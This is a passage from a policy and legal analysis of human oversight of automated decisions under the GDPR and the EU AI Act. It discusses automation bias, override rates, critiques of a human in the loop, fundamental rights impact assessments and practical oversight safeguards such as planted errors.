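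Even a little extra work also discourages correction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-generated labels and corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort. A bank creates the same obstacle if an officer can accept a refusal with one click but must write a paragraph to overturn it.

### What override rates can prove

Outside the laboratory, researchers rarely know which results were wrong, so they often measure how frequently officials depart from the software's result. Some of these rates are very low. From 2014, software in Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. Staff could change a profile but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015), a report for the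 digital rights group Panoptykon. In Catalonia, prison staff use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend. *La Vanguardia* reported in 2021 that staff departed from the tool's result in 3.2% of cases.

These numbers alone don't show whether staff missed errors, because we also need to know how many errors the software made. At the Polish rate, staff would make 58 changes in 10,000 cases. If the software had made 58 mistakes, they could have caught every one, but if it had made 500, they could have corrected at most 58, fewer than one in eight.

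A higher override rate is just as ambiguous. The loan officer in the first example overturns 390 of 10,000 decisions, or 3.9%. The bank's errors would fall from 500 to 110 if all 390 changes were corrections, and rise to 890 if all were mistakes.

Frequent overrides in American courts do not necessarily mean that judges are correcting errors. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores, reports that judges in one trial followed the recommendations 70% of the time and that several other studies found frequent overrides. But in sentencing, the defendant's race, age and employment predicted when judges departed from the advice. Black defendants tended to receive longer sentences, which suggests that some of the overrides were discriminatory.

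Which recommendations people override also matters. Sele and Chugunova found that monitors intervened less often on the least accurate recommendations, according to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026). Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine reported that people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after being told how the algorithm worked. If these findings hold in welfare offices, caseworkers will not become good reviewers through practice alone.

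Averages can also hide large differences between cases. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they disregarded middling scores but paid attention to extreme ones. Extreme scores might therefore influence decisions about individual families much more than the office's overall figures suggest.

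Software can change how officials treat people without changing any formal decision. Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, gave caseworkers in public employment agencies predictions of how long each job seeker would stay unemployed, aiming to direct more effort to people at risk of long-term unemployment. Caseworkers changed how much effort they made, but not in the intended way. An override rate would not capture this change, because there was no automated decision to override.

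### When people improved the outcome

The strongest contrary evidence comes from child protection in the United States, where social workers have minutes to decide which reported families to investigate. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681. For some families, the workers could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the authorities would later remove the child from home. They did not have to consult the score or follow it.

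Children in the group with the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams did not investigate more families overall. The teams did not simply investigate the families with the highest scores. Notes from their discussions suggest that having the score left them freer to consider matters it did not cover, such as a recent change in the family's circumstances. They also investigated fewer Black children with low scores, without a detectable increase in harm.

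Grimon and Mills see two likely reasons for this success. Workers knew what the caller had just alleged, whereas the software used only past records. They also discussed each case in teams of about five, so a colleague could challenge a hasty reading of the score. A loan officer who works alone and sees only the data the software used has neither advantage.

The trial tested whether software improves people's decisions. Testing whether people improve the software's decisions would have required a group in which the algorithm decided alone, which was neither legal nor practical. Grimon and Mills simulated such a group instead and concluded that workers with the score probably made better and more equitable decisions than the algorithm would have made alone. This conclusion is plausible but depends on assumptions about children who were never investigated.

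More direct evidence that people catch errors comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault produced wrong risk scores for some reported families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in 2020 that call workers followed the displayed score less often when it was wrong. The workers did not know about the fault, but they had other information about the families and could tell that some scores did not fit it.

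A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone in *Nature Human Behaviour* found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combinations tended to gain when people outperformed the AI and to lose when the AI was stronger. A trial with 50 physicians from the same year fits this pattern. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians with a language model scored 76% and those without one 74%, but the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

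This pattern is a problem for anyone who relies on reviewers as a safeguard, because software keeps improving. Reviewers can still be useful, since the comparison concerns average accuracy. A loan officer may predict repayment less accurately than the software and still be the only one who can find out that a debt listed against an applicant belongs to another woman with the same name.

Warnings about doubtful outputs can also help reviewers do better. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, derived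 from three other language models. This second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). However, ratings derived from other models may miss an error when all the models make the same mistake.

Outside such tests, doctors may also copy less than people fear. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a clinical trial that compared notes written by doctors with and without a chatbot's help. The researchers found no detectable difference, and so no sign that doctors were adopting the chatbot's text. But the trial does not show whether the doctors would have noticed a serious error.

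### What laboratory tasks can show about rights

Whether an experiment finds automation bias depends partly on its participants. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a stranger would reoffend. Studies that gave experts familiar tasks found much weaker evidence of the bias or none. The mammography results are an exception, so expertise alone does not reliably prevent it.

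Experiments may overstate or understate how well reviewers catch errors at work. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the later suggestions wrong, whereas a scoring system might err in one case out of a hundred. Errors that rare would give a tired officer little reason to stay alert. On the other hand, participants know that their mistakes harm no one, so they may try less hard. Most experiments last about an hour or less, so they cannot show how reviewers perform after six months of routine.

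Experiments are most useful for showing what caused a decision. If researchers give two groups the same files but different recommendations, any systematic difference in their choices must come from the recommendations. This is useful evidence on discrimination and on whether reviewers have real influence, which matters under Article 22 of the GDPR. It does not establish that a particular officer deferred to the software or discriminated against a particular applicant.

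Accuracy scores also leave out most of what procedural rights protect. If a welfare authority correctly stops a benefit without hearing the claimant, it has still treated her unlawfully, but researchers measuring accuracy would count the decision as a success. Many real cases also have no known correct answer, so researchers tend to choose tasks that do, such as a sum, a diagnosis or a rule about food stamps. The US scholar Ben Green bases a broad argument against human oversight policies on such findings, but the findings mostly concern accuracy.

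These laboratory tasks also leave out the person affected. Reviewers could not call the applicants in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment or ask Wilson and colleagues' candidates about a gap in a CV. The results are therefore most relevant to an officer working alone who checks refusals before they go out, and much less relevant to the review required by Article 22(3), in which an applicant can explain, for example, that a debt isn't hers.

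## How strong are the objections to a human in the loop?

Even a reviewer who catches many errors can be a poor safeguard. Critics say that relying on human reviewers gives false assurance, lets organisations evade the law, misplaces blame, serves the wrong purpose and rests on unexamined faith in people. Some of these objections apply only to reviewers who lack time, training or authority, but others would hold even if every reviewer were excellent. The objections are strongest against laws that treat a reviewer as enough protection, and weakest against an applicant's right to be heard by someone who can change the decision.

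### False assurance

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 documents from around the world, including laws, bills, official guidance and papers on contested American risk scores. Twenty of them restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. His argument against all three approaches runs roughly like this:

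1. Governments accept risky software because a person will oversee each decision.
2. People cannot reliably provide that oversight.
3. The promise of oversight therefore makes harmful software easier to adopt without making it less harmful.

Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS at sentencing. COMPAS is software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court knew of concerns about errors and bias, and relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that this reasoning is contradictory, because there is no reason to use the score if it may not change any sentence, and the court's concerns remain if it does.

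Agencies can also promote an algorithm's strengths and then point to the human overseer when it is criticized. Austria's public employment service praised its job-seeker scoring algorithm as objective and precise, but when critics objected, it called the algorithm just a "second opinion" that staff would review.

The best reply is that both premises are too general. Call workers in Allegheny County did notice faulty risk scores, as Green acknowledges. Lawmakers can also require a reviewer without relaxing their scrutiny of the software. In its passenger data rulings, the Court of Justice required human review of every hit and limited the criteria and databases.

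Green's argument does shift the burden of proof. A government that defends an otherwise unacceptable system by pointing to its human reviewers should have evidence that they can do the job. He proposes to make this a legal requirement, which he calls institutional oversight. Before a public agency uses an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, it would have to justify the choice in writing. Green would ban some uses outright, including facial recognition by police.

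For other uses, the agency would ask how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the software has proved in tests for that task.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy software | Software decides mostly or entirely | People decide, with software only if research shows it helps them |
| Untrustworthy software | People decide, with software only if research shows it helps them | People decide alone |

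If people were to work with the software, the agency would first test the combination in a laboratory with members of the public, then with its own staff. It would keep monitoring after launch, for example by checking whether staff override the software more often for one ethnic group. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report before the agency could use the software. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018.

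This would have exposed the missing evidence in many of the policies he surveyed. But democratic approval doesn't guarantee respect for fundamental rights. A Dutch court struck down the legislation that authorised the SyRI system. The proposal also covers only public bodies, so a private bank would need some other outside check.

### Evasion through a token reviewer

Article 22 covers only decisions that are solely automated, so an organisation may find it cheaper to add an employee who changes none of the decisions than to comply. Wagner (2019) calls the result "quasi-automation" in *Liable, but Not in Control?*.

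One of Wagner's cases is the use of passenger data to choose whom border police search. In theory, an officer can ignore the software's suggestion. But Wagner cites a figure from the EU border agency Frontex that a border guard has on average 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. Police also use the searches to test whether the software picks the right people, so an officer who skips a search leaves a gap in the test. Wagner concludes that the software in effect decides whom to search. Part of his evidence comes from private conversations with people who know the work. He also wrote before the Court of Justice set its conditions in 2022 for reviewing the software's matches.

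Organisations can also exploit the human reviewer for publicity. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare the phrase "human in the loop" to the green labels that companies put on polluting products. They trace the metaphor to robotics, where an operator receives sensor data and sends commands back to the machine. A loan decision has no such loop, so the phrase may overstate the person's control. They also point out that an applicant can lose her GDPR right to an explanation once a person is involved, which makes it harder for her to learn what that person does. They advise readers to ask for evidence that the person affects decisions.

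The usual answer to the objection that human review can be a formality is that token review does not count under Article 22, as the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's Uber ruling shows. But someone has to discover that the review is token. Wagner would therefore extend the rules on full automation to quasi-automation, which he identifies by seven signs: little time, poor qualifications, little support, missing information, no real authority, a job that makes the person adapt to the system, and heavy personal liability. He includes liability because an organisation may employ a powerless operator mainly to take the blame.

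Under his test of authority, a reviewer who rarely disagrees with the software is a probable rubber stamp, although a low override rate alone cannot show this. Green also sees a problem with relying on frequent overrides. He argues that officials who trust software only on condition that staff often overrule it should improve the software or stop using it.

Organisations sometimes evade the law by leaving people out of decisions. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) report in *Humans in the Loop* that YouTube is said to automate copyright removals partly because a human reviewer would raise expectations of a costly fair use analysis. The underlying problem is that legal duties depend on whether a person is present. That is a good reason to attach duties to decision support as well, but not to remove reviewers who have real influence.

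### Blame for what reviewers could not prevent

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, its operator can absorb the blame much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash, except that the operator protects the technology's reputation instead of the people inside.

In 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Cooling water was draining through a relief valve that had stuck open. The control room had no direct display of the water level, and the operators thought there was too much water, so they shut off the pumps that could have helped. Managers had chosen to keep the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with the clogged pipe that set off the accident, but newspapers blamed human error.

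In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman who was crossing a road in Arizona with her bicycle. The software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the car's built-in automatic braking was off whenever Uber's software was driving. The local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault, and did not rule out charges against the safety driver.

The objection to human review is that people should answer for a failure in proportion to the control they had, but adding a reviewer draws blame away from those who bought and designed the system. This happens because the reviewer's step is the most visible one, even though it is usually the only step the reviewer controls. Green describes such a case in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a false face match. The police chief, who had himself said that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed sloppy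 investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer.

Elish does not claim that this always happens. In the 1980s, for example, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses, and patients sued the manufacturer while the press blamed the computer. She also writes about public blame, mainly in the United States, rather than legal liability. Under the GDPR, the bank is responsible for unlawful processing as the data controller, and its loan officer normally is not. This protects the officer from the applicant's claim, but the bank may still dismiss her for missing an error.

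Wagner points to aviation as a model for fairer treatment. An EU regulation from 2014 calls for a "just culture", in which front-line staff are not punished for mistakes consistent with their training and experience, unless they are grossly negligent. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) similarly urges lawmakers to assign responsibility based on how an organisation sets up the human role, and to avoid "scapegoating". For example, if a bank gives an officer two hundred files a day and no way to call applicants, the bank should be held responsible for the errors she misses.

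Fear of blame can also make review worse. Crootof and colleagues cite a warning by Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau that once medical software is good enough, following it may become the accepted standard of care. A doctor who departs from it could then be liable if the patient comes to harm, which gives her a reason to agree with the software even when she has doubts. A loan officer would have the same reason if her bank investigated every bad loan she had approved against the score but never checked whether she had turned away good customers.

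These faults are serious, but employers and legislators can correct them while keeping the reviewer.

### The wrong purpose

Adams-Prassl goes further and questions the right to a human decision itself. He argues that it secures neither accurate decisions nor individual dignity, and that it poorly suits modern systems that weigh many factors at once. Instead of a general right to a human in the loop, he proposes human involvement "before, after, and above the loop".

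His conclusion about accuracy has good support, since people working with software tend to do worse than the better of the two would alone. Crootof and colleagues explain why lawmakers expect otherwise with what they call the "MABA-MABA trap", named after lists, first drawn up in 1951, of what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". Legislators assume that pairing people with software will combine human flexibility with the software's consistency, but the pairing has weaknesses of its own. Green describes one that engineers have known about since the 1980s. An organisation adopts software because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to check its predictions, which is harder than making their own.

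But accuracy is only one possible purpose of having a person in the loop. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that person might fill, such as correcting errors, justifying decisions, protecting dignity, taking responsibility or slowing a process down. A loan officer who is there to correct errors needs information that the software lacks. If her task is to justify refusals, she has to understand the score. If she only has to slow things down, she needs little more than the power to make the software wait. When a law requires a human without specifying the role, the bank has to guess which of these to provide, and it is likely to choose the cheapest. Crootof and colleagues cite the 2021 draft of the AI Act as a bad example. They advise regulators to govern the person and the software together, as they already do with railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices.

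Whether the right protects dignity depends on what dignity requires. If a person must make every serious decision, an officer who signs two hundred refusals a day formally meets that requirement, but the applicants gain almost nothing because she has never considered them as individuals. If dignity instead requires that people can influence decisions about themselves, a hearing after the refusal can protect dignity well.

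Adams-Prassl's proposal allows such hearings, because it includes involvement after the loop and legal means of contesting decisions. In lending, involvement before the loop might mean that borrowers' representatives help choose which data the bank may use, and involvement above the loop might mean that managers or a regulator audit the results. He and the defenders of human review disagree less than his verdict suggests, because both can accept that the woman with her namesake's debt should get a hearing, even if they disagree about whether an officer must first approve every refusal.

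### An unexamined faith in people

A law that relies on a person to correct faulty software needs some evidence that she will do the task better, since people make mistakes too. Koulu (2020), in *Human Control over Automation*, examined three EU policy documents on AI and found that they did not reflect earlier research on how badly people control automated systems. She warned that human oversight becomes much harder to challenge once legislators make it part of legal procedure. Her warning has partly come true, because Article 14 of the AI Act is already law, although the Act's main high-risk rules do not apply yet.

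Schwemer and Koivisto, writing on Verfassungsblog, call the assumption behind human oversight a "naïve" belief that humans are exceptional. They think overseers would need almost superhuman abilities to carry out the long list of tasks in Article 14 of the AI Act. They also suspect that people forgive human errors because such errors are familiar, so a bad practice could survive only because it is a human one.

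Familiar human errors can be arbitrary. A study cited by Crootof and colleagues found that juvenile court judges gave harsher sentences in the week after the local university's football team unexpectedly lost. In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) objects to the impulse to require a human in the loop despite evidence that automation works well in health care, transport, finance and other fields. In an earlier manuscript, she proposed that the law should sometimes forbid human involvement because it would add error and bias.

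The strongest argument for keeping a human in the loop is that people can handle cases nobody foresaw. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a driver who steers around a kangaroo at night although she has never seen one before. Similarly, suppose a benefit claimant misses a deadline because she was in a coma, and the rules excuse illness only if she reported it in time. Software that applies the rule as written will stop her benefit, whereas an official can see that the rule makes no sense here and look for a lawful way around it. A better system might recognise the problem, but somebody would still have to decide whether the system may depart from the rule.

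Green accepts this point despite his doubts about oversight. He thinks decisions with ambiguous and conflicting goals need human discretion, and that software cannot make them adequately. But an official who is allowed to excuse the woman in the coma can also excuse claimants she happens to like, and experiments suggest that some people do use their discretion this way. Because of this objection, it is not enough for lawmakers to say that a person should be involved because she is human. For every new rule, they still have to answer Schwemer and Koivisto's questions about where in the process a person is necessary, why, and what standard she should meet.

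### What an applicant gains from being heard

The drafters of the first European rule on automated decisions wanted to do more than catch errors, which much of the debate treats as the reviewer's job. *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems* (Lazcoz and de Hert, 2022) quotes a 1990 Commission document on what became the 1995 Data Protection Directive. The Commission wrote that people have an interest in participating in decisions important to them, and warned that institutions might decide solely on the basis of a person's "data shadow". On this view, the bank wrongs the woman if it decides about her without giving her any chance to influence the outcome, even if its prediction is right.

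Lazcoz and de Hert conclude that human intervention under Article 22(3) is a means to the right to contest a decision. The applicant needs somebody who can receive her argument, respond to it and change the result.

Suppose a loan applicant explains that she missed three payments while caring for her dying father. The officer listens, considers whether this should count, and still refuses the loan because her income is too low. A researcher measuring accuracy would record no gain. But the applicant has learned that the missed payments counted against her and has been able to explain them to someone with the power to agree, who considered her explanation. This has value for her even though she was refused, for reasons similar to those that make a fair trial valuable to a defendant who loses.

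The case for human review is weaker when the mistake is a simple factual one. An applicant could use an online form to report that a debt belongs to someone with the same name, and software could check the registry and recalculate her score within minutes. Discussing her case does not require a person either, since a chatbot can do that patiently and fluently. The case for a person is strongest when the applicant disputes how the bank should judge her circumstances, because somebody then has to make that judgement and answer for it.

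Koulu found that legal scholars often call human involvement indispensable without explaining why at length, but she cites two who give reasons. John Danaher argues that a legitimate procedure must let people participate in it and understand it. Mireille Hildebrandt wants to protect what is "incomputable" about individuals, and the right to contest a decision is vital to that. Both arguments support giving the applicant a hearing, but they give less support to having an officer approve refusals without contacting anyone.

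Contestation has its own limits. Reuben Binns, whom Lazcoz and de Hert cite, points out that people with money and education are better placed to challenge a decision, so a right to complain may be most useful to the people who need it least. Complaints also reveal only one kind of error, because applicants complain when a bank wrongly refuses them a loan but not when it wrongly grants them one.

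An identifiable person also helps the applicant, who then knows whom to ask. That person need not become a scapegoat, because someone else can be responsible for the system. The bank could name the loan officer as her contact and a senior manager as responsible for the scoring.

### Review as the organisation's duty

Lazcoz and de Hert want to keep human intervention but treat it mainly as part of the controller's accountability. Under Article 5(2) of the GDPR, the controller is responsible for complying with the data protection principles and must be able to demonstrate that it does. A bank would therefore have to show that its loan officers help make decisions lawful, fair and accurate.

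They also find support for this in the history of the rule. In 1992 the Commission worried that sophisticated software would look so objective that a human decision-maker might give its results too much weight and abdicate his responsibilities. So the Commission already saw that a person in the procedure would not be enough if that person simply deferred to the software.

The bank would use a data protection impact assessment to show what its officers contribute. Article 35 requires this assessment for many risky uses of personal data. It covers decision support as well as full automation, so a bank cannot avoid it by adding a reviewer. Since nobody can tell from one file whether an officer deferred to the software, Lazcoz and de Hert want the assessment to cover many decisions and the officer's incentives. The bank should also repeat the assessment while the system is in use.

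If the assessment finds that the officers only repeat the score, or that their changes don't make decisions fairer or more accurate, the bank must try another way of combining people and software. For instance, officers could investigate each applicant's circumstances while the software handles the statistical prediction. If no combination works, the decisions count as solely automated, and Article 22 prohibits them unless an exception applies.

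This is a good answer to both false assurance and evasion, because it makes evidence that reviewers are useless a reason to stop the process. Its weakness is that organisations mostly assess themselves. A bank that finds its officers have no influence may also find that it has been breaking the law, which gives it a reason not to investigate thoroughly. Under Article 35, organisations must seek the views of affected people only "where appropriate". Green's requirement of outside approval before launch would be harder to avoid, but Lazcoz and de Hert's version has the advantage of resting mostly on existing law.

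### What perfect reviewers could not fix

Green accepts that research could improve oversight. Officers do better, for example, if they record their own view before they see the software's. He doubts that such measures can remove every flaw, but it is useful to imagine a welfare office where they do. The office uses software to pick claimants for fraud investigations. Its reviewers have an hour for each file, full training and protection against unfair dismissal, and they catch every false suspicion before it reaches an investigator.

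These reviewers would still face a conflict that training cannot resolve, even though they would be more than a token presence and would have no missed errors to take the blame for. The office bought the software because it treats like cases alike, and added people to respond to differences between cases. A reviewer who wants to make an exception for a claimant in an unusual situation has to know which aim comes first, and the office or the legislature must decide that as a matter of policy.

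Green's remaining objection is that even ideal oversight cannot make an unjust system just. Such oversight can make the system harder to oppose, because the office can point to its perfect record. The honest claimants in this example all escape false accusations, but before any reviewer opened a file, the office had searched all their tax, housing and benefit records to produce its list of suspects.

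## What would human command require of the people who decide?

The reviewers in that welfare office could not undo the search of every claimant's records, because somebody else had ordered it before they opened a file. The requirements of human command therefore apply to two groups. Ministers, boards and managers decide whether to use a system, and must be able to refuse, restrict or withdraw it. Caseworkers and loan officers decide individual cases, and need the means to reach a different result from the software's. Some of these requirements are already law, while others come from guidance or from scholars, few of whom use the phrase "human in command".

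### Deciding whether to automate

A bank's board may have the formal power to withdraw its scoring software but be unable to exercise that power. If the bank has dismissed the loan officers who could assess applications themselves, it would have to stop lending if it switched the software off. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) therefore recommends that organisations identify alternatives and exit options before they deploy a system, and reconsider deployment if they cannot adequately control its risks.

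The British visa tool shows what can happen when nobody has to justify a launch. According to Popescu Ljungholm, it rated virtually every applicant green, amber or red from 2015 to 2020. Equality law already required the Home Office to consider discrimination before adopting it, and from May 2018 the GDPR required a data protection impact assessment. No authority had made the Home Office show that it had met these duties, and it promised to carry out both checks only when it withdrew the tool, after campaigners had sued.

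People in command also need to know when to withdraw a system. Under the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (May 2026), a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm should stay out of production until the organisation has dealt with the risks. The EU's passenger screening, in which reviewers rejected at least five of every six hits, is hard to reconcile with this test, although the Court of Justice accepted the screening. The checklist does not define "frequent", so a board would have to set its own limit, and should do so before launch, when it has less to lose by being strict.

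### The fundamental rights impact assessment

From 2 December 2027, Article 27 of the AI Act will require some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. Mantelero (2024) writes in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* that the European Parliament added this duty to the Commission's proposal.

The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems* reproduces the article and its recitals. Public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services such as education or housing, must assess the impact on fundamental rights of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. Other private deployers must do so only if they use AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance.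 The woman's bank is therefore covered, but a private company that uses AI to sort CVs usually is not, although recruitment software is also high-risk.

The bank's assessment must contain:

1. a description of the process in which it will use the score;
2. how long and how often it will use the system;
3. the categories of people the system is likely to affect;
4. the specific risks of harm to them;
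5. how it will carry out human oversight;
6. what it will do if the harm occurs, including its internal governance and complaint procedures.

Under the fourth heading, the bank could write that people with common names may get low scores because of other people's debts. It would then have to explain who checks for such mistakes and where an applicant can complain.

That heading is also a weakness. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Article 27 assesses the impact on rights only indirectly, through risks of harm. The welfare office with perfect reviewers could list false accusations as a risk, show that its reviewers prevent them, and never ask whether it was proportionate to search everyone's records.

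*Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a method for EU-funded AI researchers that rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right, without averaging across rights. If the assessor averaged the ratings, low scores for five rights that the system barely affects could obscure a grave threat to privacy.

Article 27 does not prohibit deployment when the assessment has a bad result. The deployer must report the results to the market surveillance authority, which enforces the AI Act, and update the assessment if it considers that something has changed. Under this article alone, a bank could report a serious risk of discrimination, describe how it handles complaints and deploy the system. Mantelero attributes such leniency to the Act's origins in product safety law. The legislature chose a standard of "acceptable" risk, which allows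 some harm in return for the benefits of innovation.

Other laws are stricter. If a data protection impact assessment shows a high risk that the bank cannot reduce, the GDPR requires the bank to consult the data protection authority before it starts the processing, and the authority can ban it. A public body that implements EU law must also respect the Charter, whatever the result of its assessment. But human command would require a named person to decide explicitly, at the end of the assessment, whether to approve the system, approve it with conditions or reject it.

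The July 2026 amendment to the Act (official text on EUR-Lex) lets the deployer refer in the assessment to relevant parts of its data protection impact assessment, or copy them in. This avoids duplicate work but also makes it easier to submit old text without reconsidering it.

The official template that deployers will have to use for the fundamental rights impact assessment is still a draft. The European Commission invites comments on it until 15 January 2027 (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, announcement of 16 November 2026). A useful addition would be a question about which findings would lead the deployer not to use the system.

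### Wider assessments and a seat at the table

Popescu Ljungholm wants to extend the assessment to all high-risk commercial uses, with a standard method, independent verification and published results. She overstates the present gap by writing that credit and insurance companies fall outside Article 27, which expressly includes them. But private employers do fall outside it.

The obvious objection to a wider scope is cost. She replies that medicines and financial products also need a risk assessment before they reach the market, and she would allow lighter procedures for smaller organisations. Independent verification may matter even more than wider scope, since Article 27 otherwise relies on self-assessment. Authorities would need staff who can examine training data and reproduce decisions, and she doubts they have them.

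The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report in its TechDispatch series, presents a broader proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux. He calls it institutionalised distrust, because it assumes that overseers can make mistakes or side with their employer. An organisation would have to justify in writing why it needs the system, rotate the people who oversee it, involve several people in decisions, and publish the results of tests of its oversight. Affected people could challenge the arrangement in court. The written justification would add to Article 27, which covers how an organisation will use a system but not why it needs one, though a data protection impact assessment already has to address necessity. The EDPS cautions that the approach may fail where the organisation's norms are biased. For example, five managers who all think that people from one district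 are unreliable won't correct each other.

The law largely lets deployers decide whether to consult the people affected. Recital 96 of the AI Act says deployers "could" involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society. Employers must inform workers about a high-risk system but do not need their agreement. The EDPS wants workers' representatives and affected communities to have "a seat at the table" in decisions about design and deployment.

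People consulted about a system can achieve little without information and influence. In 2020 the English exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS recounts that the Royal Statistical Society had offered to help review the algorithm, but Ofqual responded with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement. An external advisory group could not change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. Under human command, a welfare office would consult claimants' groups while it could still change the design of its system, and would answer their objections in writing. The groups might warn, for example, that the system will flag people with irregular wages as suspected fraudsters.

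### What the person with the file needs

A reviewer needs authority, competence, information, time and protection from reprisal. Article 26 of the AI Act will require some of these, but organisations can undermine each of them in practice.

Staff in Polish job centres rarely changed the software's profiles of unemployed people, but the EDPS notes that some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from their superiors. Staff may therefore have left profiles unchanged partly because of their managers' instructions, and training staff about automation bias could not have solved that problem.

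Targets can have the same effect. Between 2016 and 2019, an Australian system called Robodebt compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and issued debt notices. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without proper review because management rewarded volume over accuracy. Such targets give reviewers a good reason not to use their authority to stop wrong notices.

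Competence includes knowing what a score means. In the Basque Country, police and judges use a tool that estimates the risk of severe violence by a partner, and the EDPS cites reports that they often lacked the training to interpret its scores. Reviewers also need the underlying file. Popescu Ljungholm argues that oversight by a reviewer who sees only a recommendation on a dashboard, and has no protection if she overrides it, complies with the wording of the AI Act but defeats its purpose.

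She would also have organisations record the substance of each review as well as its outcome. A loan officer, for example, would give her own reasons for a decision. "Unpaid debt of €3,000, which the applicant confirmed by telephone" shows what the officer checked and gives the applicant something to dispute, whereas "Score of 41" only repeats the software's output. The bank should ask for reasons of the same length whether the officer accepts or overturns a refusal, so that correcting the software takes no extra effort.

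In *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, Anna Levitina proposes that organisations set internal standards for reviewers' qualifications and performance, and assess reviewers as part of their data protection impact assessments. The data protection officer, who independently monitors an organisation's compliance, could check that this happens. Levitina's criteria also include reviewers' moral character, which is harder for an employer to judge fairly than the number of errors they catch.

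### Which safeguards have evidence behind them?

The EDPS checklist turns many of these demands into working practices. It is not binding, even on the EU institutions for which the Supervisor wrote it. They can use it to assess themselves, but the Supervisor states that it is not a formal compliance tool. A bank or a national welfare office can also borrow from it.

| Practice in the checklist | Evidence |
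|---|---|
| A maximum workload per shift, with no other tasks during oversight | Mixed. Aviation research links time pressure to automation bias, but it did not make pathologists' mistakes more frequent |
| Authority to "stop the line", meaning to halt the whole system, without reprisal | Cases such as the Polish job centres show the harm done by pressure from managers, but not how much this power helps |
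| Independent second review of high-stakes decisions | Indirect. American social workers did well in teams, but the trial did not isolate the effect of teamwork |
| Planted errors | Airport security uses them, and research on training suggests that experience of system failures reduces automation bias |
| Testing staff without the system | Shows what they can do alone, though not whether the test improves their later work |
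| A log of every override | Provides evidence for audits, but does not itself correct anything |

Planted errors seem the most useful, because they keep reviewers alert and measure their performance. The EDPS describes how airport scanners insert fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and tell the screener at once whether she spotted them. A bank that did the same with invented applicants would have to remove them before anyone acted on their applications. The checklist allows such tests only where they do not affect real people or impair reviewers' work.

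Tests with planted errors also make override logs easier to interpret. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. If the officers also missed most planted errors, that rate would more likely reflect deference than well-founded agreement.

Testing staff without the system shows whether they could still do the work if someone withdrew it. The EDPS cites the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. The autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, who had too little training in flying manually in such a situation, lost control. A welfare office whose staff can no longer assess claims themselves would find it hard to switch the software off.

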